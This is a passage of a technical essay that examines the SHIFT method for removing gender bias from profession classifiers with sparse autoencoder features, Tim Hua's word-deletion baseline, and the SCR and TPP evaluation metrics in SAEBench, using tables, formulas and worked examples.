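| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 / 95.0 | 52.0 / 52.4 | 89.0 / 92.9 |
| Neuron skyline | 75.5 / 65.1 | 73.2 / 84.3 | 41.5 / 5.6 |
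| Feature skyline | 88.5 / 80.8 | 54.3 / 53.7 | 62.9 / 56.7 |
| Oracle | 93.0 / 95.0 | 49.4 / 50.6 | 91.9 / 93.1 |

A classifier's profession and gender accuracies are enough to work out how it does on people who fit the training pattern and people who break it. Let $a$ be its average profession accuracy on male professors and female nurses, and $b$ its average on male nurses and female professors. On the first pair, an answer that is right about profession is also right about gender. On the second pair, it is right about exactly one of them. With equal groups, the profession accuracy $P$ and gender accuracy $G$ are therefore

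$$P = \frac{a+b}{2}, \qquad G = \frac{a+(1-b)}{2}$$

which gives $a = P + G - \tfrac{1}{2}$ and $b = P - G + \tfrac{1}{2}$.

For the original Pythia classifier, $a$ is 99.3 per cent and $b$ is 24.5 per cent. The classifier got about three quarters of the male nurses and female professors wrong, which is much worse than guessing, though a classifier that used only gender would have got all of them wrong. SHIFT raised $b$ to 84.5 per cent but lowered $a$ to 92.5 per cent. Retraining the probe then raised $b$ to 91.1 per cent and $a$ to 95.1 per cent.

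Before retraining, SHIFT on Gemma has a worst-group accuracy of only 50.0 per cent, but gender has little to do with the remaining errors, since $a$ and $b$ are close, at 77.5 and 74.5 per cent. For one group to score 50 when its pair averages 74.5, the other group in the pair must score 99. The classifier was therefore probably assigning far too many people to one of the two professions, whatever their gender. Switching off 43 features may have pushed every biography's score in the same direction without moving the cut-off between the professions. Retraining can correct this because it fits a new cut-off as well as new weights, and it raised the worst-group accuracy to 92.9 per cent.

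### What each comparison controls for

The oracle is a probe trained on the balanced set with correct profession labels, so it shows what a linear probe can achieve on these activations when gender is uninformative. On their project page, Marks and colleagues say SHIFT achieves the same performance as the oracle. This is true of average accuracy, where retrained SHIFT is within 0.1 points of the oracle on both models, but on Pythia's worst group SHIFT is 2.9 points behind. The published table has no error bars, so it's hard to tell how much that gap means.

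Ablating the same number of random features checks whether any disturbance of this size would help. This ablation, which an earlier version of the paper lacked, had essentially no effect on either model, but it is a weak control. In each Pythia SAE, only 12 to 45 per cent of features were active even once on a batch of 512 tokens. Most of the 55 random features may well have been at zero throughout a typical biography, and setting them to zero would have changed nothing. The random features can't have come from the circuit, because any 55 of its 67 features would include at least 43 of those that Marks and colleagues judged irrelevant, and ablating those would have had an effect.

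The feature skyline tests how well the person chose which features to remove. The researchers used the balanced set's gender labels to find the features that contribute most to gender accuracy, 55 in Pythia's circuit and 43 in Gemma's, and ablated them. Nobody could do this with only the ambiguous set, so it is meant to show how well an ideal choice of features would do. Without retraining, SHIFT matched the skyline's average accuracy on Pythia and was 4.8 points lower on Gemma. Marks and colleagues conclude that people chose the best features to remove, or nearly the best.

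This conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because the two selections must overlap heavily. Both take 55 features from the same 67, so they share at least 43, and on Gemma they share at least 40 of 43. Ablating the whole circuit and retraining the probe would better measure the value of the person's judgement. If that worked equally well, inspecting the features would have added little. The paper doesn't report this comparison, which would be especially informative for Gemma, where the person spared only three features.

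SHIFT also appears to beat the feature skyline on Pythia's worst group, by 76.0 to 62.9. The skyline picks features by their effect on gender accuracy, so it needn't be the best choice for the worst group. But the 62.9 is inconsistent with the skyline's other two figures for Pythia, which imply averages of 92.8 and 84.2 per cent for the two pairs of groups. If any group scored 62.9, the other group in its pair would have to score more than 100. The figures for retrained SHIFT on Gemma have a much smaller mismatch: the worst group scores slightly above the average of its pair. Marks and colleagues may have calculated worst-group accuracy on a different sample from the other two figures. Whatever caused the mismatch, the 13-point advantage is poor evidence that the person outdid the skyline.

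Marks and colleagues planned to run SHIFT on neurons to find out whether the SAEs were necessary, but almost none of the neurons were interpretable, so they couldn't tell which ones to remove. Instead they gave neurons an advantage by using the balanced set to select 55 of them (43 for Gemma), which they set to their average activations. This helped far less than SHIFT on Pythia, and on Gemma it left the classifier worse than the original. Their explanation is that the neurons most involved in predicting gender are also useful for predicting profession.

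That is good evidence that a few dozen features are easier to remove cleanly than a few dozen neurons, but it doesn't show that removing neurons can't work. In the grammar experiments, accounting for the same behaviour took many times more neurons than features, so 55 neurons may be too few.

Concept bottleneck probing is the only rival method in the table that needs neither SAEs nor labels that separate gender from profession. The researchers chose 20 keywords related to the two jobs, such as "hospital", "triage", "tenure" and "dissertation". They took the model's activation vector for each keyword and subtracted the average of all 20. They then measured each biography's similarity to the resulting vectors and trained a probe on those 20 similarities. The method still requires a person who knows the task, but that person chooses concepts for the classifier to use rather than rejecting irrelevant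 ones.

On Pythia, this closed about two thirds of the gap in worst-group accuracy between the original classifier and retrained SHIFT. On Gemma it closed about nine tenths, and its gender accuracy of 50.1 per cent was closer to ideal than SHIFT's. Retrained SHIFT still had higher profession accuracy, by 9.8 points on Pythia and 4.8 on Gemma. But twenty keywords and no circuit discovery produced most of the improvement on Gemma, the larger model. The method is also limited because it needs keywords that don't carry the spurious cue themselves. The vector for "nurse" may contain some femininity, which could be why gender accuracy on Pythia stayed at 60.1 per cent.

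### What the authors concluded and what they did not compare

Marks and colleagues conclude that SHIFT almost completely removed both classifiers' dependence on gender, and that retraining repaired the damage to Gemma without bringing the bias back. The results on the balanced set support this. They also conclude that the method depends critically on properly selected SAE features, but the comparisons with random features and neurons support that only relative to other ways of ablating parts of the network.

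Every method in the table changes the model's activations, the probe's inputs, or the data that supplies its labels, and none changes the text of the biographies. This omission is surprising because the paper that introduced the dataset, by De-Arteaga and colleagues, included a list of words to delete. Using the list requires knowing that gender is the problem, which SHIFT doesn't formally require. But someone applying SHIFT would also know this after reading through dozens of features for pronouns and gendered names.

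This baseline is still worth including, even though deleting the words did not remove the bias in the 2019 results. Those classifiers had to separate 28 occupations, including similar ones such as physician and surgeon, where a weak hint about gender can change the prediction. Nurses and professors are much easier to tell apart. With the pronouns gone, the remaining words identified gender only about two thirds of the time, so a probe trained on edited biographies of male professors and female nurses would probably rely on profession rather than gender.

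## What deleting gendered words showed

Tim Hua tried the missing baseline in a 2025 post, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*. Hua deleted gendered words from the biographies, trained a new probe on the remaining text, and got about the same accuracy as SHIFT. Hua also repeated SHIFT with only some of the 55 features that Marks and colleagues had removed, to see which parts of the method mattered. Hua worked mainly with Pythia-70M but thinks the criticism also applies to Gemma-2-2B, because it concerns the dataset. Hua concludes that Bias in Bios is a bad test of SHIFT, not that SHIFT is a bad method.

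### Switching off part of the circuit

Ten of the 55 features come from the SAE for the word embeddings, and the other 45 come from SAEs further into the network. Hua switched off one group at a time. The table gives percentage accuracies on the balanced set without retraining, and its first two rows are Marks and colleagues' figures.

| Features set to zero | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
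| None | 61.9 | 24.4 |
| All 55 | 88.5 | 76.0 |
| The 10 embedding features | 85.6 | 72.3 |
| The 45 other features | 84.0 | 58.5 |

The embedding features alone give 89 per cent of SHIFT's gain in average accuracy and 93 per cent of its gain on the worst group. This is a striking result because of what an embedding is. In Pythia, the vector that enters the first layer for a token depends only on which token it is. It doesn't depend on the neighbouring words or the position in the text. An embedding feature therefore has the same activation every time "she" appears. If $\mathbf{e}_j$ is the embedding of token $j$ and $G$ is the set of ten features, then setting them to zero replaces that embedding with

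$$\mathbf{e}'_j = \mathbf{e}_j - \sum_{i \in G} f_i(\mathbf{e}_j)\,\mathbf{v}_i$$

wherever the token occurs. Most tokens activate none of the ten features and keep their old vectors. Someone could make this edit once, save the new table of embeddings, and run the classifier without an SAE from then on.

So this part of SHIFT is a word filter. It removes less information than deleting the words, since "she" loses whatever the ten features represent, but later layers may still receive the information that it is a pronoun. Circuit discovery is also hardly needed to find these features. An average token activates only three features in the embedding SAE, so a person could probably find most of the ten by running a few gendered words through the model and noting which features were active.

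The 45 other features are harder to interpret. Switching them off raises average accuracy by 22.1 points, nearly as much as the 23.7 points from switching off the embedding features. SHIFT can therefore achieve much of its accuracy gain without the embedding features, and the title of Hua's post is a little too strong. But the two gains add up to 45.8 points, while switching off all 55 features gains only 26.6, so much of the gain from one group can also come from the other.

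The simplest explanation is that the two groups are on the same pathway. An embedding feature for "she" feeds later features that respond to "she", so switching off either one interrupts the same signal. If so, the later features are mostly copies of the word detectors.

However, accuracy can make two separate effects look like one. Suppose the words about nursing in a male nurse's biography contribute $+40$ to the probe's score, "he" contributes $-30$, and his first name contributes another $-30$. The total is $-20$, so the probe labels him a professor. Removing either "he" or the name raises the total to $+10$, so the probe labels him a nurse. Each ablation corrects the label, even though they remove different words. Measuring how far each ablation moves the probe's score would help separate the two explanations, but Hua reports only accuracies.

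Under either explanation, the later features may do little more than detect words. Marks and colleagues write that many nodes in the profession circuit "simply detect" gendered pronouns or names. Even the feature that promotes "husband" and "née", which is in the attention output of the fourth of six layers, responds to female-related words. Some word detectors have to be in later layers. If the model splits an unusual first name into several tokens, no embedding feature can correspond to the whole name, because the model has to combine the tokens first. A filter with a list of names could still replace a later feature that detects the whole name.

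The two groups of features differ more on worst-group accuracy. With the embedding features left on, average accuracy is 84 and worst-group accuracy is 58.5. If the four groups of test examples are equally large, the other three average 92.5, compared with 92.7 when all 55 features are off. Leaving the embedding features on therefore lowers accuracy by 17.5 points in the worst group but barely changes the average of the other three.

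This could be due to leftover gender information, but it may also be because the cut-off between the two professions moved, as it probably did in SHIFT on Gemma before retraining. Hua gives no results after retraining for either group of features, so the gap between 72.3 and 58.5 is weak evidence that the embedding features matter more.

SHIFT also worked on Gemma without any embedding features, but that leaves open whether it needs anything beyond word detectors.

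### Deleting the words

For the main experiment, Hua removed pronouns, possessive pronouns and gendered honorifics from the biographies. De-Arteaga and colleagues also deleted each person's first name, but Hua doesn't mention doing so. Hua then trained a linear probe on the biased data, averaging the activations over all tokens as Marks and colleagues had done.

| Method | Activations | Average | Worst group |
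|---|---|---|---|
| SHIFT with retraining | Pythia, layer 4 | 93.1 | 89.0 |
| Word deletion | Pythia, layer 1 | 93.7 | 89.2 |
| Word deletion | Pythia, layer 4 | 86.5 | – |
| Word deletion | Another model's embeddings | 92.7 | – |

The layer numbers start from zero, so layer 4 is the penultimate layer and layer 1 is the second.

SHIFT with retraining is the fair comparison for word deletion, because both methods train the probe on the biased data after removing gender information. SHIFT without retraining uses a probe trained before the removal, so comparing it with deletion would give deletion an unfair advantage.

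Deletion on layer 1 scores 0.6 points higher than SHIFT on average and 0.2 points higher on the worst group, but these differences are too small to mean anything. The last row of the table, which uses the other model's embeddings, helps to show this. There the oracle, which is supposed to be the ceiling, got only 89 per cent, 3.7 points less than the probe trained on biased data without gendered words. Hua notes that the de-biased probe came out ahead for one particular random seed, and a gap this large in the wrong direction suggests that the figures vary a good deal. Deletion on layer 1 and SHIFT on layer 4 are best read as equally good.

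Hua concludes from the last experiment that a working probe for this task doesn't require a language model. This is slightly overstated, because the embeddings come from training a language model and may well put "RN" close to "nurse", so that the probe doesn't have to learn both. But after training, an embedding table is a list with one vector per token, and a probe that uses only this list gets 92.7 per cent without any computation that combines words.

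### Why a word filter is enough

It can do so because the probe averages over the whole text. When a probe reads the embeddings directly, its score for a biography of $T$ tokens is

$$s = \frac{1}{T}\sum_j n_j\,(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{e}_j) + c$$

where $n_j$ is the number of times token $j$ appears and $\mathbf{w}$ and $c$ are what the probe learned. Each word has a fixed vote, $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{e}_j$, and the score depends only on which words occur and how often. Researchers call this a bag-of-words classifier, because shaking the words into a different order changes nothing.

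Take two invented biographies as the whole of a biased training set. The nurse's is "She treats patients. She trained at a hospital." The professor's is "He teaches students. He trained at a university." Suppose each word's vote is the number of times it appears in the nurse's biography minus the number of times it appears in the professor's. (The first step of training produces votes in these proportions if the words' vectors are perpendicular and equally long.)

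| Word | Vote |
|---|---|
| she | +2 |
| treats, patients, hospital | +1 each |
| trained, at, a | 0 each |
| teaches, students, university | −1 each |
| he | −2 |

Suppose a male nurse's biography reads "He treats patients. He trained at a hospital." The two uses of "he" contribute $-4$ and the three words about nursing contribute $+3$. The score is $-1/8$, so the probe labels him a professor. If someone deletes "he" and "she" from all the biographies and retrains the probe, only the words about the job can separate the two professions. The male nurse's score becomes $+3/6$, and the probe correctly labels him a nurse.

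In this example, the model doesn't need to infer that the text is about a man or carry that information from one sentence to the next. Such a simple classifier can't distinguish "She left a university to teach at a hospital" from "She left a hospital to teach at a university", because the two sentences contain the same words. On a dataset full of such pairs, the probe would have to use something the model computes from word order, but the Bias in Bios task evidently contains too few of them to make this necessary.

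The two real biographies in Hua's post show why. In both, words about the job outnumber words about gender once the pronouns are deleted. The nurse's biography contains "she" four times and "her" once, and it uses "nurse", "nurses" or "nursing" five times. Without the pronouns, only "mother" and two uses of "Alison" identify her as a woman. The professor's biography contains "he" and "his" once each, "professor" twice and "university" four times.

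Treating the average as a bag of words is exact for the probe on embeddings, probably a good approximation for layer 1, and a rougher one for layer 4. In the deeper layers, a token's activation still contains much of its own embedding, but the model has added information from earlier tokens, so "hospital" can affect the probe's prediction differently in different biographies.

Deleting pronouns works mainly because pronouns define the gender labels, so the cue is limited to a handful of words. Averaging is only part of the explanation. Marks and colleagues tried a probe that read only the final token, and chose averaging because it made the baseline and oracle classifiers slightly more accurate. Hua's embedding experiment depends on averaging, because an embedding probe that read only the final token would get only one word. But deleting pronouns would remove the same cues from a final-token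 probe, because the cues would never reach the model.

### Comparing the methods on the same layer

Word deletion matches SHIFT only if it may use a different layer from SHIFT. On layer 4, the layer SHIFT uses, deletion reaches 86.5 per cent, which Hua describes as "not great". SHIFT scores 6.6 points higher with retraining and 2.0 points higher without it.

For someone who just wants an unbiased classifier, the probe may read any layer, as long as that layer can be chosen without the balanced set, because SHIFT is meant to work without such data. Hua doesn't explain how layer 1 was chosen. If Hua tried several layers and kept the one with the best balanced accuracy, the baseline used labels that a person in SHIFT's position wouldn't have. One could reasonably argue for an early layer without using labels, since someone who believes the intended signal lies in individual words should read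 the model before it mixes them. But that argument is easier to accept after seeing the result.

One possible reason for the drop between the layers is that the model infers gender from the cues that deletion leaves behind and spreads this information across the text. Suppose a male nurse's biography contains "father", which has a vote of $-10$ on layer 1. By layer 4, each of the 40 tokens after it might carry a faint trace of maleness, with a vote of $-0.5$. These traces add up to $-20$, twice the original word's vote, and averaging over tokens includes all of them.

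If this is right, SHIFT removes something on layer 4 that a pronoun filter misses. Its error rate there is 6.9 per cent, about half the 13.5 per cent for deletion. This is the best sign in Hua's results that SHIFT does more than delete pronouns, and the headline comparison does not show it.

This is modest evidence, because SHIFT also removed features for gendered names and for words like "husband", so a longer list of deleted words might close the gap. Deletion also leaves odd sentences such as "After completing education, was a Visiting Assistant Professor", which might disturb the deeper layers more than the early ones. Some of the gap could also come from noise, or from differences between Hua's probe training and that of Marks and colleagues.

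Two quick experiments would help. One is to delete first names and family words as well and train on layer 4 again. The other is to switch off only the ten embedding features and then retrain the probe on layer 4. If the second experiment reached about 93 per cent, a fixed edit to the vocabulary would match SHIFT on SHIFT's own layer, and the 86.5 would look like the result of clumsy deletion. If it stayed near 86, switching off the later features would be removing something that the vocabulary edit can't. Running SHIFT on layer 1, where there are fewer features to inspect, would also be useful.

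### Two claims about SHIFT

Marks replied in the comments under Hua's post and accepted its main point, that other methods can match SHIFT on this task when given the same resources. He then distinguished between trying a method on a practical problem to see whether it works as intended and trying it to see whether it does better than simple alternatives.

On the first point, he thinks the experiment is still informative, because SHIFT could have failed by leaving too much gender information in the activations, but it didn't. Hua's experiments give no evidence against this.

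The second claim fails on this task, and Marks thinks people underrate how much that matters. He anticipates a defence of SHIFT: word deletion is a hack that happens to work here, one can easily imagine tasks where it would fail, and there's no reason to expect SHIFT to fail on them too. He doubts the last step. SHIFT may have worked here only because it was essentially equivalent to deleting gendered words, in which case we should expect it to fail wherever deletion fails.

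Hua's results only partly support this worry. The ten embedding features act as a word filter and account for most of the improvement, as expected if the two methods were equivalent. But strictly equivalent methods should also do equally well on the same layer, and these two don't. The published figures still don't rule out that SHIFT is equivalent to deleting a longer list of words.

Marks is uncertain and thinks only experiments on other tasks can settle the question. He counts SHIFT's results without embedding features, on Pythia and Gemma, as "very weak evidence" that it would work more generally. That seems about right, because a method that works without embedding features might be using either broader concepts or the word detectors in the next layer.

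In another exchange, Marks lists deletion among several simple baselines that recently did well against SAEs. Another is semantic search, which retrieves texts by meaning. It was a good baseline in an auditing game, in which investigators try to discover an objective that researchers have hidden in a model. A third is linear probes, which can also identify spurious correlations.

He draws two lessons from such results. The first is that the task was less impressive than it looked, so success on it is weaker evidence that SAEs in particular are useful. The second is that interpretability beats the alternatives on fewer tasks than people realised, so interpretability as a whole matters less. He thinks people should almost always draw the second lesson when an obvious baseline that involves no interpretability beats an SAE.

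Hua draws only the first lesson, and blames the dataset. That is the fairer conclusion from a single result, because deleting gendered words from one dataset whose gender labels come from pronouns can't show that useful tasks for interpretability are rare. The evidence for the second lesson is that the same thing has happened repeatedly, on tasks researchers had picked because they expected interpretability to help.

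### Finding a cue and removing one

Deleting gendered words requires knowing that gender is the problem, whereas SHIFT could expose a correlation nobody had noticed. Marks mentions this in his reply as a minor advantage.

The profession experiment didn't test this advantage, and anyone who read a few of the biased biographies would notice that all the nurses were women. One could also find the cue systematically, without looking inside the network, by scoring each word on the share of nurses' biographies that contain it minus the share of professors' biographies that do. If "she" appeared in 95 per cent of the nurses' biographies and 2 per cent of the professors', it would score 93 points. A person could then read the highest- and lowest-scoring words, judge which have nothing to do with the job, delete those and train a new probe.

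This procedure follows the same steps as SHIFT, with words in place of features. It uses the same biased data and human judgement, and it doesn't require anyone to suspect gender in advance. The pronouns would almost certainly be near the top of the list. Neither Hua nor Marks and colleagues report trying it. Until someone does, we don't know whether SHIFT is better than a word count even at finding the cue. It would be if the cue didn't show up in individual words, but here it does.

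In a separate comment, Marks says he isn't sure that interpretability is useful for discovering spurious correlations. For him, the impressive part of the profession experiment is that once people know about the cue, they can use interpretability to remove it without labelled data that isolates gender. As far as he knows, the only other techniques that work under these conditions are concept bottleneck methods, which he thinks are arguably a kind of interpretability too.

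This defence has a problem on Bias in Bios, because deleting words also removes a known cue without such labels, and it only requires someone to list a dozen words. Marks concedes in a footnote that the task was easier than he had expected, and that he is now less confident that SHIFT would work on a more complicated correlation. He maintains that the conceptual argument survives, since there may be cues that people know about but can't isolate with data. His example is a model that might tell people either what it thinks is correct or what they think is correct, which no list of words can separate.

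The argument survives, but the profession experiment no longer does much to support it. Before Hua's post, one could treat the experiment as a small working example of the general idea. It now looks like a case where the general idea isn't necessary. The experiment didn't include tasks that would test whether SHIFT can handle a cue that people can describe but can't find in the text.

In the same comment, Marks says that he never expected exhaustive and highly accurate interpretability to be worth much more than a vague, approximate kind. He chose the project to find out what people could do with only a little insight into a model. After publication, he wrote privately that "doing something cool despite our circuits not being super-informative was the goal". This is a sensible aim for an application, but it makes SHIFT a poor test of circuit discovery, because the better a method works with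 a rough circuit, the weaker its success is as evidence that the circuit is accurate.

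## How the test became a score for sparse autoencoders

The year before Hua tried deleting words, other researchers turned the profession experiment into a way to grade SAEs. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so people who built SAEs mostly graded them on sparsity (how few features are active on each token) and fidelity (how well those features reconstruct the activation). Neither measures whether the features are useful. An SAE with unlimited features could have one for every possible activation. It would score perfectly on both measures, but we would learn nothing about the model from it.

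*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) proposed grading SAEs on a task instead. If an SAE gives gender its own features, switching them off should improve a biased profession classifier. If it mixes gender with other things, the classifier should improve less or get worse. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues then made this test, which they call Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR), one of eight measures in *SAEBench* (2025), a suite they ran on more than 200 SAEs. Marks co-wrote both papers.

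### Choosing features without a person

In SHIFT, a discovery algorithm proposes features and a person decides which to remove. The 2024 paper replaced the algorithm with a simpler calculation. For a concept such as "woman", a probe with weights $\mathbf{w}$, and a feature with direction $\mathbf{v}_i$ and activation $f_i$, the attribution score is

$$I_i = (\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v}_i)\,\big(\bar f_i^{\,+} - \bar f_i^{\,-}\big)$$

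where $\bar f_i^{\,+}$ and $\bar f_i^{\,-}$ are the feature's average activations on texts with and without the concept. Suppose a feature for "she" has $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v}_i = 2$ and an average activation of 1.5 on women's biographies and 0.1 on men's. Its score is $2 \times 1.4 = 2.8$. A feature for full stops might have $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v}_i = 5$, but if its average activation is 3 on both, it scores 0.

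This calculation is exact when the probe takes as input the same activations that the SAE rewrites. The probe's output is then a sum of one term per feature, $f_i\,(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v}_i)$, plus terms for the constant and the error. Zeroing a feature removes only its own term, so the attribution score equals what the feature adds to the gap between the probe's average outputs for the two groups.

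It also means the calculation ignores everything the model does before that layer. It uses no earlier features and no connections, so the test no longer involves discovering a circuit. SCR can still be informative about SAEs, but a good SCR score is not evidence that any circuit-discovery method works.

To replace the person, Karvonen and colleagues gave a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the five passages that activated a feature most and the five tokens it promoted most. The model rated, from 0 to 4, how strongly the feature related to each concept. The researchers had labelled 60 examples themselves, and they adjusted the instructions where the model's ratings differed from theirs. Afterwards, agreement measured by Cohen's κ, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. If two raters would agree half the time by chance,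 these values correspond to agreeing on 72 and 79 per cent of features. The researchers seem to have measured agreement on the same examples they used to adjust the instructions, so it could be lower on new features.

The judge often gave a 0 to features that were related to a concept, so the researchers counted any score of 1 or more as related. The instructions define a 1 as meaning that no passage directly concerns the concept, though single words may be distantly connected to it. In one worked example, a feature for television and radio gets a 4 for "filmmaker". A person deciding what a profession classifier may use would probably apply a stricter standard.

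The 2024 paper also tested a version without the judge, in which the researchers trained a second probe to predict the spurious cue and switched off the features with the highest attribution to that probe. The judge rated most of these features interpretable, and SAEs' scores with and without its filter correlated at 0.81. SAEBench uses only the version without the judge, to avoid the cost and possible biases of one. It ablates between 5 and 500 features per SAE and focuses on 20, a number that a person could still inspect.

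### Working out the score

The score compares three accuracies on the balanced set:

$$S = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

$A_{\text{base}}$ is the biased probe's accuracy, $A_{\text{abl}}$ is its accuracy after the ablation, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a probe trained directly on the intended signal. A score of 0 means the ablation did not help, and 1 means it recovered all the accuracy lost to the bias.

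Applying the formula to the published accuracies for Pythia-70M, where the base is 61.9 per cent and the oracle 93.0, gives these scores:

| Method | Accuracy | $S$ |
|---|---|---|
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 1.00 |
| Word deletion, layer 1 | 93.7 | 1.02 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 0.86 |
| Word deletion, layer 4 | 86.5 | 0.79 |
| Ten embedding features only | 85.6 | 0.76 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 0.69 |

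The best SHIFT result and the best word-deletion result both score close to the maximum under the formula, although SHIFT requires reading dozens of features and word deletion requires only a list of pronouns.

None of these numbers is an SCR result, because the setups differ from SCR's. Hua trained a new probe on edited text, and the layer 1 number should be calculated with a base and oracle from layer 1. SCR uses one SAE, switches off a fixed number of features and doesn't retrain the probe, so plain SHIFT, at 0.86, is the method in the table closest to SCR.

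Omitting retraining can greatly lower the score. For the same ablation, Marks and colleagues' results on Gemma-2-2B correspond to scores of 0.30 before retraining and 1.00 after. The ablation alone had almost eliminated the classifier's dependence on gender, and the remaining errors probably came from a misplaced cut-off. A low SCR score can therefore mean either that the SAE failed to isolate gender, or that it isolated gender well but the ablation shifted the classifier's scores for all biographies in the same direction.

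### What else changed in automation

SHIFT's main appeal was that it needs no labelled examples in which gender and profession disagree, but the probe for the spurious cue does need them. A gender probe trained on the ambiguous set would be identical to the biased profession probe, so it couldn't tell gender features from nursing features. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that choosing features this way corresponds to the feature skyline, which Marks and colleagues had included as something a real user could not do.

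That is acceptable if the aim is only to rank SAEs. The labels show whether an SAE has features for gender, and an SAE without them would be no use to a person either. But the score is then weak evidence of how useful an SAE would be in the situation SHIFT was meant for. Someone who has biographies with both labels can train the oracle, which scores 1 by definition and needs no SAE. In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that other methods outperform SAEs on several of its tasks, which they kept for coverage. Their charts also include a baseline that uses principal component analysis, a standard way to find the main directions of variation in data. Like the comparisons in the original SHIFT experiment, this baseline changes the activations but not the text.

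Automation also required a biased probe, because SCR can't measure the removal of gender from a classifier that hardly uses it. The 2024 paper reports that probes on Gemma-2-2B hardly used gender when trained with a large batch size (the number of examples per training step), and predicted it with less than 55 per cent accuracy. A smaller batch size produced probes that used both signals. The researchers also chose pairs of classes for which the biased probe was at least 60 per cent accurate on both labels.

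Even so, the Gemma probes relied mainly on profession. To get a large effect, the researchers reversed the test by switching off profession features and measuring how much gender prediction improved. The table shows percentage accuracies on balanced data, and the "after" figures are the best from any SAE.

| Model and pair | Gender before | Profession before | Gender after | Profession after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
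| Pythia-70M, professor/nurse | 77 | 72 | 52 | 91 |
| Pythia-70M, architect/journalist | 86 | 63 | 53 | 88 |
| Gemma-2-2B, professor/nurse | 64 | 86 | 83 | 65 |
| Gemma-2-2B, architect/journalist | 69 | 80 | 94 | 55 |

The reversed test is a legitimate way to check whether an SAE separates gender from profession, even though nobody needs a gender classifier that ignores people's jobs. The test might be harder for a word filter than the original test, because words about a job are much more varied than pronouns. However, the Gemma results are not evidence that SAEs can remove gender bias from a larger model's profession classifier. Marks and colleagues did find a strongly gender-biased probe on Gemma, but they had looked for the layer where the probe generalised worst.

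These choices also affect what we can conclude when SCR separates good SAEs from bad ones. Karvonen and colleagues present this separation as a main result. On Gemma, two newer designs beat the standard one: TopK SAEs, which keep only a fixed number of the largest activations, and JumpReLU SAEs, which set activations below a learned threshold to zero. But the team had increased the number of ablated features until the SAEs differed significantly, and had preferred probe settings that separated SAEs better. Because they tuned the test to separate SAEs, the separation is weak evidence that it measures SAE quality. Their other checks are more informative. Scores rose during SAE training, reaching 85 per cent of their final level in the first tenth, and were highest for TopK and JumpReLU SAEs with between 20 and 100 active features per token.

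### Where the intervention happens, and a second dataset

An appendix to the 2024 paper repeats the original experiment on Pythia-70M with SAEs in different parts of the network:

| Features available for ablation | Profession accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 59 |
| Standard SAEs, embedding and layers 0–4 | 88 |
| Standard SAE, embedding only | 86 |
| Standard SAEs, layers 0–4 | 84 |
| Standard SAEs, layers 3–4 | 81 |
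| Standard SAEs, layers 3–4, residual stream only | 79 |
| One TopK SAE, layer 4 residual stream | 90 |

Hua later got nearly the same accuracies for the embedding alone and for layers 0–4, and used them to argue that SHIFT worked mainly through individual words. Karvonen and colleagues instead used the table to point out that one TopK SAE does better than the 16 standard SAEs that Marks and colleagues needed.

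This result is evidence in favour of TopK SAEs, and it partly answers the criticism that the method depends on embedding features. But a layer 4 feature can still be a detector for "she", so the experiment doesn't show whether the removed features do more than detect words.

A second dataset, made up of Amazon reviews, makes the score less dependent on pronouns. The intended signal is the product category, and the spurious cue is whether the review is positive or negative. A biased training set might contain only positive reviews of books and negative reviews of CDs. The 2024 paper ran this test only on Gemma, because probes on Pythia-70M were poor at recognising product categories. SAEBench uses four pairs of product categories and four pairs of professions.

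The sentiment labels come from reviewers' star ratings, so no short list of words defines them the way pronouns define gender in the biographies. For example, "Not as good as I hoped" is negative but contains "good". Filtering out a few hundred words like "excellent" and "refund" might still remove most of the cue, since reviewers usually use obvious words to give their opinions. Neither paper tries this, so we don't know how much difference the second dataset makes.

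### Targeted Probe Perturbation

SCR needs data with two labels that can be made to coincide, which few datasets have. Karvonen and colleagues therefore added Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP), which works on any text with several classes. They train one probe for each class, such as dentist, attorney or accountant. They then switch off the features most important to one probe and measure how much accuracy every probe loses. If $A_j$ is the accuracy of the probe for class $j$, and $A_{i,j}$ is its accuracy after the ablation of the features for class $i$, the score is

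$$S_{\text{TPP}} = \operatorname*{mean}_{i}\,(A_i - A_{i,i}) \;-\; \operatorname*{mean}_{i\neq j}\,(A_j - A_{i,j})$$

Suppose that switching off the features for dentists lowers the dentist probe's accuracy from 95 to 65 per cent and the other probes' accuracy by 2 points on average. If the same happens for every class, the score is $0.30 - 0.02 = 0.28$. (Both papers print the differences with the opposite sign, which would make this score negative, and the 2024 paper has maxima where SAEBench has means.)

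A word filter could also score well here, since deleting "dentist", "dental" and "teeth" would presumably lower the dentist probe's accuracy without affecting the attorney probe's.

TPP failed one of its sanity checks. Without the judge, an untrained SAE with random weights scored relatively well on Gemma. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to the SAE having about 9,000 features active at once, when the activations have only 2,304 dimensions. They describe this as a problem with TPP, but the chart they cite is captioned as SCR, so the problem may affect both scores.

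A rough calculation shows how this can happen. The SAE has 18,432 features, 8 for every dimension, and two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. But the 50 features that happen to align best with a given probe have an average similarity to it of about 0.06, and their sum has a similarity of about 0.4. If these features are similarly active, switching them all off removes a substantial part of the signal the probe measures, even though none of them represents anything. Other probes are affected much less because they point in other directions.

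Training fixes the problem by making the SAE sparse, and the scores with and without the judge then begin to agree. The failure may still matter in practice, though few people would want to use an SAE with 9,000 active features. SAEBench later found that TPP was highest for SAEs with more than 400 active features per token, well above the usual range of 20 to 200. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that very sparse SAEs have to combine several concepts in one feature. It's also possible that TPP gives dense SAEs higher scores simply because they are dense, as it seems to have done for the untrained SAE. SCR doesn't show the same pattern.

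### Comparisons with random networks and random features

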